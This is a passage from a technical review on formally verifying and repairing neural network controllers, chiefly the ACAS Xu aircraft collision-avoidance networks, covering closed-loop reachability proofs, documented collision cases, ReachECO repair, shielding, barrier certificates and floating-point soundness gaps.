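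An earlier version had a stronger guarantee. Damour and colleagues, who introduced Safety Nets in 2021, divided the input space into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes and used verifiers to check that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. If the verifiers could not confirm this for a box, its table entry was added to the list of exceptions, so an inconclusive check used memory but did not weaken the guarantee. Damour and colleagues covered only one value of τ and one speed for each aircraft. Christensen and colleagues report that the best configurations from that work needed 122 to 218 MB for the networks. The exceptions used less than 0.2 MB.

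## Whether a network that meets its specification prevents collisions

Every repair method so far aims to produce a network that meets its input-output specification. What matters in the air is whether the aircraft collide. Getting from the first claim to the second takes three premises:

1. The properties cover the states that matter, including those early in an encounter, when there is still time to turn.
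2. A controller that obeys the properties at every step keeps the aircraft apart.
3. The assumptions about motion are right: how fast the ownship turns, how soon it responds and what the intruder does.

If any of these is false, all 45 ACAS Xu networks could pass every check and the aircraft could still collide. "Collision" here means a near midair collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically).

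### Obeying a property at every step

Suppose φ3, which forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder approaches head-on, applied at every distance, not just between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. A controller that alternated every second between advising strong left and strong right would always satisfy it. The ownship's heading would swing back and forth by 3 degrees, and it would fly almost straight. If the two aircraft started 10,000 feet apart at equal speeds, the ownship would be only about 130 feet off its original line when they met.

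A network can satisfy a sensible property at every step and still fail to keep the aircraft apart. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the original HorizontalCAS paper, calls the ACAS Xu properties "only sanity checks" and includes the aircraft's motion in its own analysis.

### Closed-loop reachability

The authors of that paper describe their method in more detail in a companion paper. There, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, alternate between the network's advice and the aircraft's motion:

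1. Divide the state space into small boxes, called cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find every advisory that the network gives anywhere inside it.
3. Mark all the cells in which an encounter can begin.
4. For each marked cell and each of its possible advisories, compute every position the aircraft could reach one second later. Mark all the cells that these positions overlap.
5. Repeat step 4 from the newly marked cells.

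The analysis fails if it marks a cell that contains a collision. If the set of marked cells stops changing before that happens, the controller is safe at all future times, because every later step would give the same set.

The method over-approximates by assuming that any advisory found in a cell could occur anywhere in it, and by rounding positions up to whole cells. Suppose one cell covers altitude gaps from 100 to 150 feet, and the network always gives an advisory that widens the gap by 10 to 20 feet per second. One second later, the gap is between 110 and 170 feet. This range overlaps the original cell, so the method marks that cell again at every later step, even though the real aircraft leaves it within five seconds. Cells 10 feet wide would solve the problem, but there would be five times as many.

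A failed proof does not show that the controller is unsafe. In a test on a toy car that has to climb a hill, Julian and Kochenderfer could guarantee success only with disturbances up to 0.25, but the car still succeeded in simulations with worst-case disturbances of 0.5.

For HorizontalCAS, the analysis used 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion verifier queries, which took 227 hours of processor time. It proved that the aircraft never collide and always stay at least 1,046 feet apart once they are at the same altitude. The proof makes these assumptions:

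- The ownship flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185.
- The intruder flies straight.
- The ownship responds at once and turns at exactly 1.5 or 3.5 degrees per second, or flies straight when clear of conflict.
- The sensors make no errors.

A second proof covers VerticalCAS, the climb-and-descend version, with an intruder in level flight.

### How much error the guarantees tolerate

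Julian and Kochenderfer then relaxed the assumptions to see when the proofs would fail:

| System | Change to the assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | Turn rates slightly different from the nominal ones | Not proved |
| HorizontalCAS, retrained | Turn rates up to 0.2 degrees per second off | Safe |
| HorizontalCAS | Intruder as fast as the ownship | Not proved |
| HorizontalCAS | Position errors of up to 5% of the distance | Not proved |
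| VerticalCAS | Accelerations up to 5 ft/s² off | Safe |
| VerticalCAS | Accelerations up to 6 ft/s² off | Not proved |
| VerticalCAS | Pilot up to 3 seconds late | Not proved |
| VerticalCAS, no second reversal allowed | Pilot up to 3 seconds late | Safe |

Even for the retrained networks, the horizontal guarantee holds only if the intruder turns at no more than 0.2 degrees per second. The table behind HorizontalCAS was calculated for an intruder turning at up to 1 degree per second. The limits differ because the table's calculation weights each outcome by its probability, whereas the proof has to exclude every possible collision, however unlikely.

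Some of the failures come from the controller, not only from loose bounds. If the ownship is slightly below the intruder, VerticalCAS advises a descent. A pilot who responds late may still be following an earlier advisory to climb, and pass above the intruder. The system then advises a climb, just as the pilot starts to descend. This can continue until the aircraft collide. With position errors, many HorizontalCAS cells allow both strong left and strong right advisories, so the analysis cannot rule out the weaving controller described above.

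The fixes did not require new input-output properties. For the late pilot, a rule outside the network prevents a second reversal. For HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerts in the table and trained new networks on it. These networks turn the aircraft earlier and more often.

### Searching backwards from a collision

HorizontalCAS fixes both speeds, so its proof doesn't cover the original 45 networks, which accept a wide range of speeds. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no one had proved that those networks prevent collisions from every starting state. Two studies then verified them in closed loop for particular encounters with small sets of starting states. One, led by Diego Manzanas Lopez, used star sets in the tools NNV and nnenum.

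Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions across the full range of starting states and speeds. To make the task as easy as possible for the controller, they assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Each encounter starts with the aircraft farther apart than the networks' maximum range of 60,760 feet.

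They also changed the controller slightly by quantising the state, which means rounding it to a grid before giving it to the network. All states that round to the same grid point get the same advisory, so one run of the network is enough to find it. The method doesn't require analysing the ReLUs and works for a network of any size.

The search starts from collisions and goes back in time:

1. Divide all possible collision states into small pieces.
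2. For each piece and each advisory, compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states where they give that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain.

If nothing remains for any piece, no path leads to a collision and the quantised controller is safe. If a path goes back beyond 60,760 feet, the quantised controller allows a collision. Bak and Tran then replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, Bak and Tran halve one of the grid spacings and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows the quantised controller to be safe or finds a collision with the original networks.

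The first grid had spacings of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. It gave 1,267,200 pieces:

4 positions × 11 ownship speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 previous advisories × 2 types of vertical motion

On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision within a minute. The original networks also led to collisions from the same starting states, so no refinement was necessary.

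### Four collisions

Bak and Tran published details of four collisions. Angles are measured anticlockwise from the ownship's heading, and speeds are in feet per second. The last column shows what would have happened if the ownship had flown straight instead of following the system's advisories, calculated from the published starting states.

| | Distance | Bearing of intruder | Relative heading | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | If the ownship had flown straight |
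|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62,001 ft | 63.3° | −110.7° | 140 | 1,113 | They pass within about 490 ft |
| B | 61,462 ft | 165.0° | −17.0° | 114 | 1,100 | They pass about 4,300 ft apart |
| C | 61,019 ft | 45.9° | −91.4° | 964 | 1,198 | They are about 56,000 ft apart when they reach the same altitude |
| D | 60,960 ft | −42.8° | 126.0° | 111 | 390 | They pass within 100 ft |

In C, the aircraft start 75 seconds from losing vertical separation. In the others, they are at the same altitude throughout.

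In **Collision A**, the system advised a weak right turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but the aircraft still came within 309 feet of each other. The ownship had enough time to turn away, although Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help by allowing an earlier turn. At 140 feet per second, a strong turn has a radius of about 2,700 feet. A steady strong turn in either direction, starting at the first advisory, would have kept the ownship at least 2,500 feet from the intruder's path. The system instead advised weak right turns for most of the encounter.

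In Collision B, the intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already clear of its path. After seven seconds the system advises a weak right turn, which takes the ownship back into that path. The two aircraft pass within 254 feet of each other. Bak and Tran find this case especially concerning because the collision would not have happened without the system.

**Collision C.** This collision also would not have happened without the system. If both aircraft had flown straight, they would have crossed while vertically separated and then moved apart. Instead, the system turned the ownship right for more than a minute, until the two flew close together. The final distance is 498.5 feet, 1.5 feet inside the limit.

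Collision C also depends on how the software chooses among the networks. Bak and Tran list the sixth value of τ as 50 seconds, but Katz and colleagues list 40. With 40, a different network would have given the advice on ten of the 76 steps, so this collision needs rechecking. The other three collisions involve only the networks for τ = 0, so the discrepancy doesn't affect them.

The encounter in **Collision D** lasts 159 seconds, although the aircraft would have met after about 131 seconds if both had flown straight. Shortly before the collision, the advice switches from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder's bearing jumps from −180° to +180°. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. Christensen and colleagues suspected that the same jump caused errors in their HorizontalCAS networks.

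These collisions are also strong evidence that the published properties leave out states that matter for safety. Properties φ1 to φ4, the only ones that cover most of the networks, apply only when the ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the ownship is slower than that in all four collisions. Proving that a network satisfies these properties, or repairing it so that it does, therefore places no constraint on its advisories in these encounters. Katz and colleagues had proved φ3 and φ4 for all five networks that could give advice in encounters A, B and D.

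### What Bak and Tran could prove

Since many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran tried again with ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With spacings of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, they proved the quantised controller safe. The proof covered 3.7 million pieces and took about 32 minutes. When they lowered the speed range to 950–1,000 feet per second, they found collision C.

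The proof applies to the controller that rounds its inputs, not to the original one. An aircraft could use the rounding controller, which Bak and Tran suggest might make certification easier. The proof also checks distances only at whole seconds, so it could miss a collision between them. Aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in half a second. This may matter little in practice, because a slightly different starting distance would usually move such a collision onto a whole second. But ruling out these collisions would require an analysis in continuous time.

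The quantised ACAS Xu controller was also safe at the fixed speeds used for HorizontalCAS, and the proof took 61 seconds. The collisions therefore do not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's guarantee, because they occur at speeds that their analysis left out.

Random simulation found some collisions but missed the more surprising ones. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. In another 150 million with a changing altitude gap, the rate was about one in 21 million. Nearly all the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, although one sentence in the paper reverses the two speeds. No simulated collision had an intruder as slow as the one in D or an ownship as fast as the one in C.

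### Properties that do guarantee separation

An input-output property can guarantee closed-loop safety if it is derived from the system's motion. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) do this in general form in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion.

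The main example is a car approaching a slower one. Suppose it is closing at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and decides once a second whether to brake. It needs 10 metres to match the slower car's speed. At a gap of 25 metres, it may coast for another second, because that leaves 15 metres. At 18 metres it must brake, because coasting would leave only 8.

This rule concerns a single decision, but every permitted decision leads to a state from which braking still works, so a controller that always follows the rule never crashes. Such a rule, called a control envelope, permits many different controllers, and a mathematician can prove it safe once, without considering any network. The states from which the proof works form its "invariant". A verifier then only has to check that the network makes a permitted decision in every state of the invariant. If it does,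 the safety proof applies to the network too, however long it runs.

The stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, so the boundary of the unsafe set is curved, and ordinary network verifiers can't use it. Teuber and colleagues replace each curve with straight pieces and run an ordinary verifier. They then check each linear region that appears unsafe against the exact curve, which is manageable because the network is a single linear function on that region.

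They applied the method to eight VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory except clear of conflict. Each has six hidden layers of 45 units, which makes it larger than Julian and Kochenderfer's networks. The intruder flies level and is 6 to 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Unsafe regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | – |
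| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

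In one of the unsafe cases, the ownship has been told to climb, and the network reverses this to a descent. The aircraft collide six seconds later, although they could have avoided each other.

"Unsafe" has a stricter meaning here than in the reachability proofs. Teuber and colleagues check every state from which a collision is still avoidable, whether or not the system would ever reach it. Julian and Kochenderfer follow only encounters that the system has handled from the start. A network could therefore fail the first test and pass the second. Passing the first gives a stronger guarantee, because it still holds if a gust or a late pilot response puts the aircraft in an unexpected position within the invariant.

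Even the two "safe" results leave out clear-of-conflict advisories, as the earlier proof of the envelope did, so a network that fails to warn at all would still count as safe. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, a partial search found unsafe advice from these two networks as well.

*Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications (2020)* takes a related approach, building the network so that it can never give an "unsafeable" advisory, one after which no later advice could ensure a safe outcome. This did not reduce accuracy in the paper's collision-avoidance test.

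### Closed-loop tools in 2025 and 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of verification tools that includes a category for systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compares five tools on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four of those tools on the same benchmarks and reports almost the same set of solved problems. The largest change was in speed, with JuliaReach's time on a double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14.

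None of the 12 benchmarks uses the horizontal ACAS Xu networks. The only collision-avoidance benchmark is VerticalCAS, with the ownship 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descending. The ownship must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for ten seconds. Three of the tools tried it, each taking less than half a second per case:

| Initial descent | Pilot uses middle acceleration | Pilot uses worst acceleration |
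|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

JuliaReach tried only the middle acceleration. Otherwise the tools agreed on every case.

These violations are not collisions, because the test ends at least 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation and the ownship still has time to move away. No network could have passed the test in the two fastest descents. Starting 129 feet above the intruder and descending at 25.5 feet per second, the ownship is only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even with the strongest response in the model. The descent at 22.5 feet per second is the most informative case, because the same network passes or fails depending on how hard the pilot pulls up.

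Closed-loop verification is well behind open-loop verification. Its benchmarks use networks with at most five hidden layers and fewer than a thousand units, yet most tools still can't solve some of these benchmarks. A spacecraft-docking benchmark remains unsolved because its speed limit is nonlinear. Closed-loop verification is difficult because errors build up over time, since each step starts from the over-approximation left by the last one.

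Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, try to bring the speed of open-loop tools to this problem. They join the network and the equations of motion for all time steps into one graph and compute linear bounds on it. Bounding all the steps together preserves the connection between earlier and later states, which step-by-step methods tend to lose. If the bounds are too loose, their algorithm splits a ReLU or a range of aircraft states. They report significant improvements over earlier tools but call scalability the central obstacle.

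### How much the collisions count against the properties

The 45 networks are only an early prototype, which limits what we can conclude from these collisions. But it limits what we can conclude from any proof or repair of those networks just as much, so it doesn't make the open-loop properties better evidence of safety.

Encounters A, B and C are also unusual because the intruder flies at 650 knots or more, above the 600 knots that the ACAS Xu standard covers. D is harder to dismiss because the ownship flies at 66 knots and the intruder at 231. In all four, the intruder flies straight, which is about the easiest behaviour to avoid.

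A system can also be worth having if it sometimes causes a collision but prevents many more. Bak and Tran report that an earlier simulation study, which included sensor errors, estimated the probability of a near midair collision with the networks at about one in 10,000. Such an estimate is the right basis for deciding whether to use the system, but it doesn't help find the encounters that need fixing.

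Open-loop checks are useful mainly because they are quick and find real faults, such as the φ8 violation in N2,9. Closed-loop methods also depend on them, since Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis consists largely of billions of small open-loop queries. A network that violates a property deserves closer examination, but satisfying the property is weak evidence that the aircraft will stay apart.

The ACAS Xu repair studies described earlier measured which properties the repaired networks met and how often they still agreed with the original networks. Neither measure shows whether the repaired networks avoid collisions. The closest example of a closed-loop test is by Julian and Kochenderfer, who checked their retrained HorizontalCAS networks with the full reachability analysis. But they retrained the networks to tolerate more variation in the turns, not to satisfy an input-output property.

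Bak and Tran's public code could test the repaired ACAS Xu networks on the four encounters in seconds, because it only needs to run the networks. Most repairs would probably not prevent the collisions. Plain repair by Yang and colleagues left 99.74% of advisories on random inputs unchanged. If the changed ones were spread evenly, a 60-second encounter would have about an 86% chance of containing none of them.

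## Repairing a controller with its future motion taken into account

To prevent a collision, a repair has to change the command that made it unavoidable, which may come several steps before the crash. Take the car from the control-envelope example, which approaches a slower one and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Suppose its controller brakes only when the gap is below 10 metres:

| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Command |
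|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 28 m | 10 m/s | Coast |
| 1 s | 18 m | 10 m/s | Coast |
| 2 s | 8 m | 10 m/s | Brake |
| 3 s | 0.5 m | 5 m/s | Brake |

The car crashes a tenth of a second later. Its last two commands were already the best available, so the one to correct is the earlier command at 18 metres. If the car brakes there, it can coast for the next second, brake again at 5.5 metres and match the other car's speed with 3 metres to spare.

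### The losing set

The losing set contains the unsafe states and every state from which no sequence of actions can avoid a later violation. For this car, at closing speed v, it contains every state with a gap below v²/10 metres. The states at 8 and 0.5 metres are in the set, and the one at 18 metres is not.

An engineer who knows the set can repair the controller one decision at a time by forbidding every action that leads into the set, as with a control envelope. But the set is often unknown. Kresse and colleagues point out that computing it exactly can take too long, and that for sufficiently general systems no algorithm can always do it.

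### How ReachECO works

Their method, ReachECO, starts with only the unsafe states in the losing set and adds other losing states as it finds them. It repairs "differentiable weightless controllers" rather than ReLU networks. Engineers train these controllers by gradient descent, but the result is a Boolean circuit made mostly of small lookup tables. The circuit compares each input with fixed thresholds, which divide the state space into box-shaped cells, and the command is the same everywhere in a cell. A verifier therefore needs to run the circuit only once per cell, as with Bak and Tran's rounded version of ACAS Xu.

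The procedure goes as follows:

1. Follow boxes of states forward from the starting states by closed-loop reachability, one control interval at a time.
2. If a box could reach an unsafe state during the interval, or end it in a known part of the losing set, mark the box as failed.
3. For a failed box, search for another action that is safe for one step.
4. If there is none, go back to the box that led there and search for two safe steps, then three, and so on. If the search reaches the starting states without success, return "unknown".
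5. Store every safe continuation found as a constraint on the controller.
6. Use a constraint solver to choose one action per cell so that all the constraints hold, staying close to the original controller.
7. Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

In the car example, the forward analysis fails at 0.5 metres. No action works there or at 8 metres, so the search goes back to 18 metres, where braking works. The search also has to record the losing states it finds along the way. From 18 metres, the car could brake once and then coast twice. All three steps are safe, but they bring the car back to a gap of 0.5 metres at 5 metres per second. If that state is already in the losing set, the search rejects this plan and has the car brake a second time.

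With boxes instead of single states, one action can lead to several boxes in different cells, and each box needs its own safe continuation. Constraints can also conflict, because one encounter may require a left turn in a cell where another requires a right turn. The solver can assign only one action to each cell, so ReachECO goes further back in time to avoid the conflict.

The finished repair is a table of corrections that runs beside the original circuit. The correction is zero in every cell not listed in the table, so the controller's commands there do not change. By contrast, the patch networks described earlier also change commands in a narrow strip around each repaired region.

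### What the guarantees assume

Kresse and colleagues prove three things about the procedure.

If ReachECO returns a controller, no path from the starting states reaches an unsafe state within the certified number of steps. If the set of reachable states stops growing, this guarantee holds for all time. The soundness proof assumes that the over-approximations contain every possible motion, so the guarantee depends on the model of the vehicle. For tasks with a goal, the guarantee covers the motion only until the system reaches the goal.

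The procedure always terminates, either with a repaired controller or with "unknown", provided that there are finitely many cells, actions and time steps and that the solver finds a joint solution whenever one exists. Repair by repeated retraining is not generally guaranteed to terminate.

Completeness is the weakest of the three in practice. If some controller on the same grid of cells would pass the same approximate safety checks, ReachECO is certain to find a certified controller provided it tries every action at every step, which Kresse and colleagues call "largely aspirational". A narrower search also succeeds if it happens to include the passing controller's actions. An answer of "unknown" therefore doesn't show that no safe controller exists, since a finer grid, tighter bounds or a wider search might find one.

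### Cruise control

In the first test, one car follows another at constant speed. The controller receives the gap and the relative speed and acts ten times a second. Before repair, the five trained controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO certified all five as safe for all time, from starting gaps of up to 100 metres. Their average reward also rose from 2,434 to 3,861, as expected given the 2,000-point penalty for a crash.

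The repairs took about 19 seconds on average when ReachECO was given only the unsafe set, compared with 2 seconds when it was given the exact losing set. But the 19-second version had other help. Its search tried only one alternative action, full braking, which is always the right emergency action in this task. A search over 11 actions was infeasible at this range, because it needed to look 11 or more steps ahead. At a shorter range of 30 metres, Kresse and colleagues could compare the options:

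| What the search was given | Average time |
|---|---|
| 11 actions, no record of the losing set | 163 s |
| 11 actions, losing set recorded during the search | 29 s |
| 11 actions, part of the losing set computed in advance | 11 s |
| Full braking only, losing set recorded during the search | 5 s |
| Exact losing set | 3 s |

The simulated car is also unrealistic. It can brake at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times as hard as a road car.

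Retraining also worked when given the exact losing set, but it changed the command in far more states. Retraining the same circuits until they passed took 25 seconds and changed the command in 97% of states, compared with 8% for ReachECO with the same information. For ReLU networks, retraining took about half an hour and changed the command in 48% of states. REASSURE's patches changed the command in 1.2% of states on a ReLU network that was safer to begin with, but the verifier could not process the patched network, so that repair has no closed-loop proof.

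### Docking and driving around obstacles

In the docking task, a 12-kilogram spacecraft has to approach a target without exceeding a speed limit that falls with distance, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.2 at the target. The analysis followed it for more than 850 one-second steps. ReachECO certified all three controllers until they docked:

| Controller | Safe simulated runs before repair | Cells changed | Total time |
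|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 15 min |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 23 min |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 65 min |

The repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total, even though the third controller had been failing in almost a quarter of its runs. So few cells can affect many runs because most of them are near the docking point, where every run ends up. As a circuit, the repair needs about 6,400 lookup tables, nearly as many as the whole original controller, which needs about 6,900.

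This set of starting states is larger than the one in the docking benchmark that the closed-loop competition tools have not solved. But Kresse and colleagues trained their own circuits instead of using the competition's network, so that network remains unproven.

The last test involves a car that steers around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 of the 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. Simulated runs almost never visit some of these cells. The original controller may have had rare faults there, or the bounds may have been too loose to show that it was safe. The simulations can't show which is true, because 1,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

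Kresse and colleagues did not test ReachECO on ACAS Xu or the rocket lander. The rounded ACAS Xu controller has the right form for it because it gives one advisory per cell, but the search might have to go back many decisions. At 140 feet per second, the ownship's speed in Collision A, an aircraft needs about 12 seconds of a strong turn, or 12 decisions, to move 500 feet sideways. The rocket lander has nine inputs, and dividing each into only 20 intervals would give 512 billion cells, although ReachECO would examine only those that the rocket can reach.

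### Shielding

A shield also keeps the system out of the losing set, but it acts while the system is running. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield in advance by treating control as a game. At each turn the environment makes a move and the controller responds, and the controller loses if the system ever becomes unsafe. The shield allows only actions after which the controller can still avoid losing. It can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the chosen action and replace it only if it is unsafe.

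The guarantee depends on a simplified model of the environment that includes everything the real environment might do. For a car heading towards a cliff, the model has to show how early the car must slow down. The network can be of any size and can even keep learning, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the controller works.

Computing a shield for every situation in advance can be too much work. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) describes a shield that instead calculates, between decisions, the lowest achievable probability of a later violation for each possible next action. The shield blocks actions that are too risky compared with the safest one. This limits the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because even the safest action may be dangerous.

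Kresse and colleagues say their repaired controller is similar to a shield that is computed in advance and acts in only a few cells. The repaired controller needs no safety calculations or backup controller during operation. A shield that calculates online can respond to an unexpected obstacle, but ReachECO would have to be run again to account for one.

### Retraining on failed runs

Another approach is to simulate whole runs and retrain the controller on those that fail. In the cruise-control comparison, Kresse and colleagues tried this by rewarding five ReLU controllers for keeping a larger gap throughout each run. None became fully safe, even in simulation.

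Fixing some runs can break others. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) divide the starting states into small regions and protect those from which a verifier proves that the controller succeeds. Their algorithm, ISAR, then makes random changes to the controller's weights to fix the failing regions one at a time. It rejects any change that makes a sampled run from a protected region fail.

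They tested it on an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds, and on the "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a car has to get out of a valley:

| Task and method | Failing regions repaired | Proven regions lost | Regions proven afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, ISAR | 730 of 896 (81.4%) | 0 of 141 | 173 |
| Underwater vehicle, no protection | 730 of 896 (81.4%) | 9 of 141 | 132 |
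| Mountain car, ISAR | 123 of 523 (23.5%) | 0 of 366 | 469 |
| Mountain car, no protection | 189 of 523 (36.1%) | 29 of 366 | 485 |

"Repaired" means only that 100 sampled runs from the region all succeeded. The verifier took about four minutes per region on the underwater vehicle, so Lu and colleagues ran it only before and after the repair. After the repair, it proved only 173 of the vehicle's 2,000 regions. On the mountain car, the unprotected method repaired more regions than the protected one and left more of them proven. Protection still makes sense if people already rely on the controller in the regions that worked before.

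### Barrier certificates

Failed runs also tend to show the problem too late. In the car example, a monitor that records only crashes would never flag the state at 18 metres. A barrier certificate can, because it gives every state a number that shows whether the system is still on a safe path. A function B is a barrier certificate for a controller if it meets three conditions:

- B is zero or less at every starting state.
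- B is above zero at every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the next value of B is at most λ times the current one, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

If B is zero or less now, the third condition keeps it there at the next step and every step after, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. This proves safety over unlimited time by checking only single steps, but someone first has to find a suitable B.

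For a car that always brakes, B = v²/10 − gap works because full braking never increases B. Under the faulty controller, B goes from −18 to −8 to 2 as the gap shrinks from 28 to 18 to 8 metres. The step from −8 to 2 violates the third condition whatever λ is, so a monitor that checks this condition flags the state at 18 metres, where the mistake occurs.

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, tested this idea on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. They trained one network as the controller and another as its barrier certificate, then retrained both on the states that the monitor flagged:

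| Method | States flagged | Share of time in safe states |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.99% |
| Flagging only actual violations | 878 | 96.61% |
| Also flagging broken certificate conditions | 548 | 99.13% |

The certificate led to a better repair with fewer flagged states. But these are percentages of flight time, not of flights. The monitored flights lasted two minutes, so at 99.13% a drone would still be in an unsafe state for about one second per flight on average. The method also needs no model of the drone's motion, which makes it easier to apply but rules out a proof. Yu and colleagues say that a repaired controller could in principle be worse than the original, although they never saw this happen.

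### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start with a controller that already has a valid barrier certificate. Then a permanent new obstacle appears, as might happen in a mine. Their method keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere except in a box around the obstacle, and tries three repairs inside the box:

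1. Reuse an existing controller and certificate, changing only the last layer of the certificate network. A linear program finds the new weights.
2. Adjust the controller as well.
3. Retrain both, but only for states in the box.

To cover every state in the box, the method checks a grid of points and requires each condition to hold with a margin large enough to allow for how much the functions can change between grid points. It must also check the border, where the system switches from one certificate to the other. The value just after each crossing must be at most λ times the value just before it, or the system could leave one safe region in a state that the other certificate does not cover.

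Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one at a time, to each of four small control tasks, and the method restored the proof in all 20 cases. The first obstacle was the hardest, as the first repair attempted failed in all four tasks and two of them needed local retraining. For later obstacles, the method could reuse the controller and certificate from the previous obstacle, and the first repair attempted was enough in 15 of 16 cases.

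Retraining the controller and certificate from scratch succeeded within two hours in only three of the 20 cases. The main result, that local repair is 17.3 times faster on average, comes from those three cases, where it was 22, 26 and only 3.5 times faster. After five obstacles, the repaired controller's average reward was 16.2% lower than the original's. Some loss may be unavoidable, since the original controller did not have to avoid any obstacles.

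When Lv and colleagues shrank the margin around the obstacle to 60% of its default, all three repairs failed on every task, probably because the controller then started to react too late. Larger margins gave the controller more room but made the repair take longer.

Lv and colleagues also compared the method with a shield over 200 runs per case. In one task with three obstacles, repair took 96 seconds in total and all runs succeeded, while the shield took 573 seconds and 97% succeeded. Repair is done only once, whereas the shield adds computing time to every run. If the shield's time is spread evenly across runs, repair takes less time overall after 33 to 180 runs, depending on the case. The shield would be the better choice for an obstacle that soon disappears, and they do not claim that repair is better in general.

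## What a proof leaves out when the controller is deployed

A proof about a neural network treats it as a mathematical function with exact inputs. The aircraft runs a program that rounds its results and works from imperfect measurements. The verifier that produced the proof may also have bugs. Rounding, measurement error or a verifier bug can each break the guarantee, even if the specification is right and the model of the aircraft's motion is accurate.

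### How rounding can change an advisory

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits in single precision and 16 in double. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴.

Suppose a network computes its weak left score as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. If its clear of conflict score is 0.5 and the lowest score wins, the network's advisory is clear of conflict in double precision and weak left in single. The order of the terms matters too, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both precisions. Two computers with the same weights and inputs can therefore produce different advisories.

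Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from a formally verified tool that proves robustness in exact arithmetic. The false certificates found for ordinary image classifiers involved changes to the image of only 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in single precision, and 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ in 16-bit precision. Murray found no false certificates when searching around real test images at the usual sizes of change, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits.

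Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the network was almost the same, and its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The tool still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were now false. Similar changes to two other networks produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

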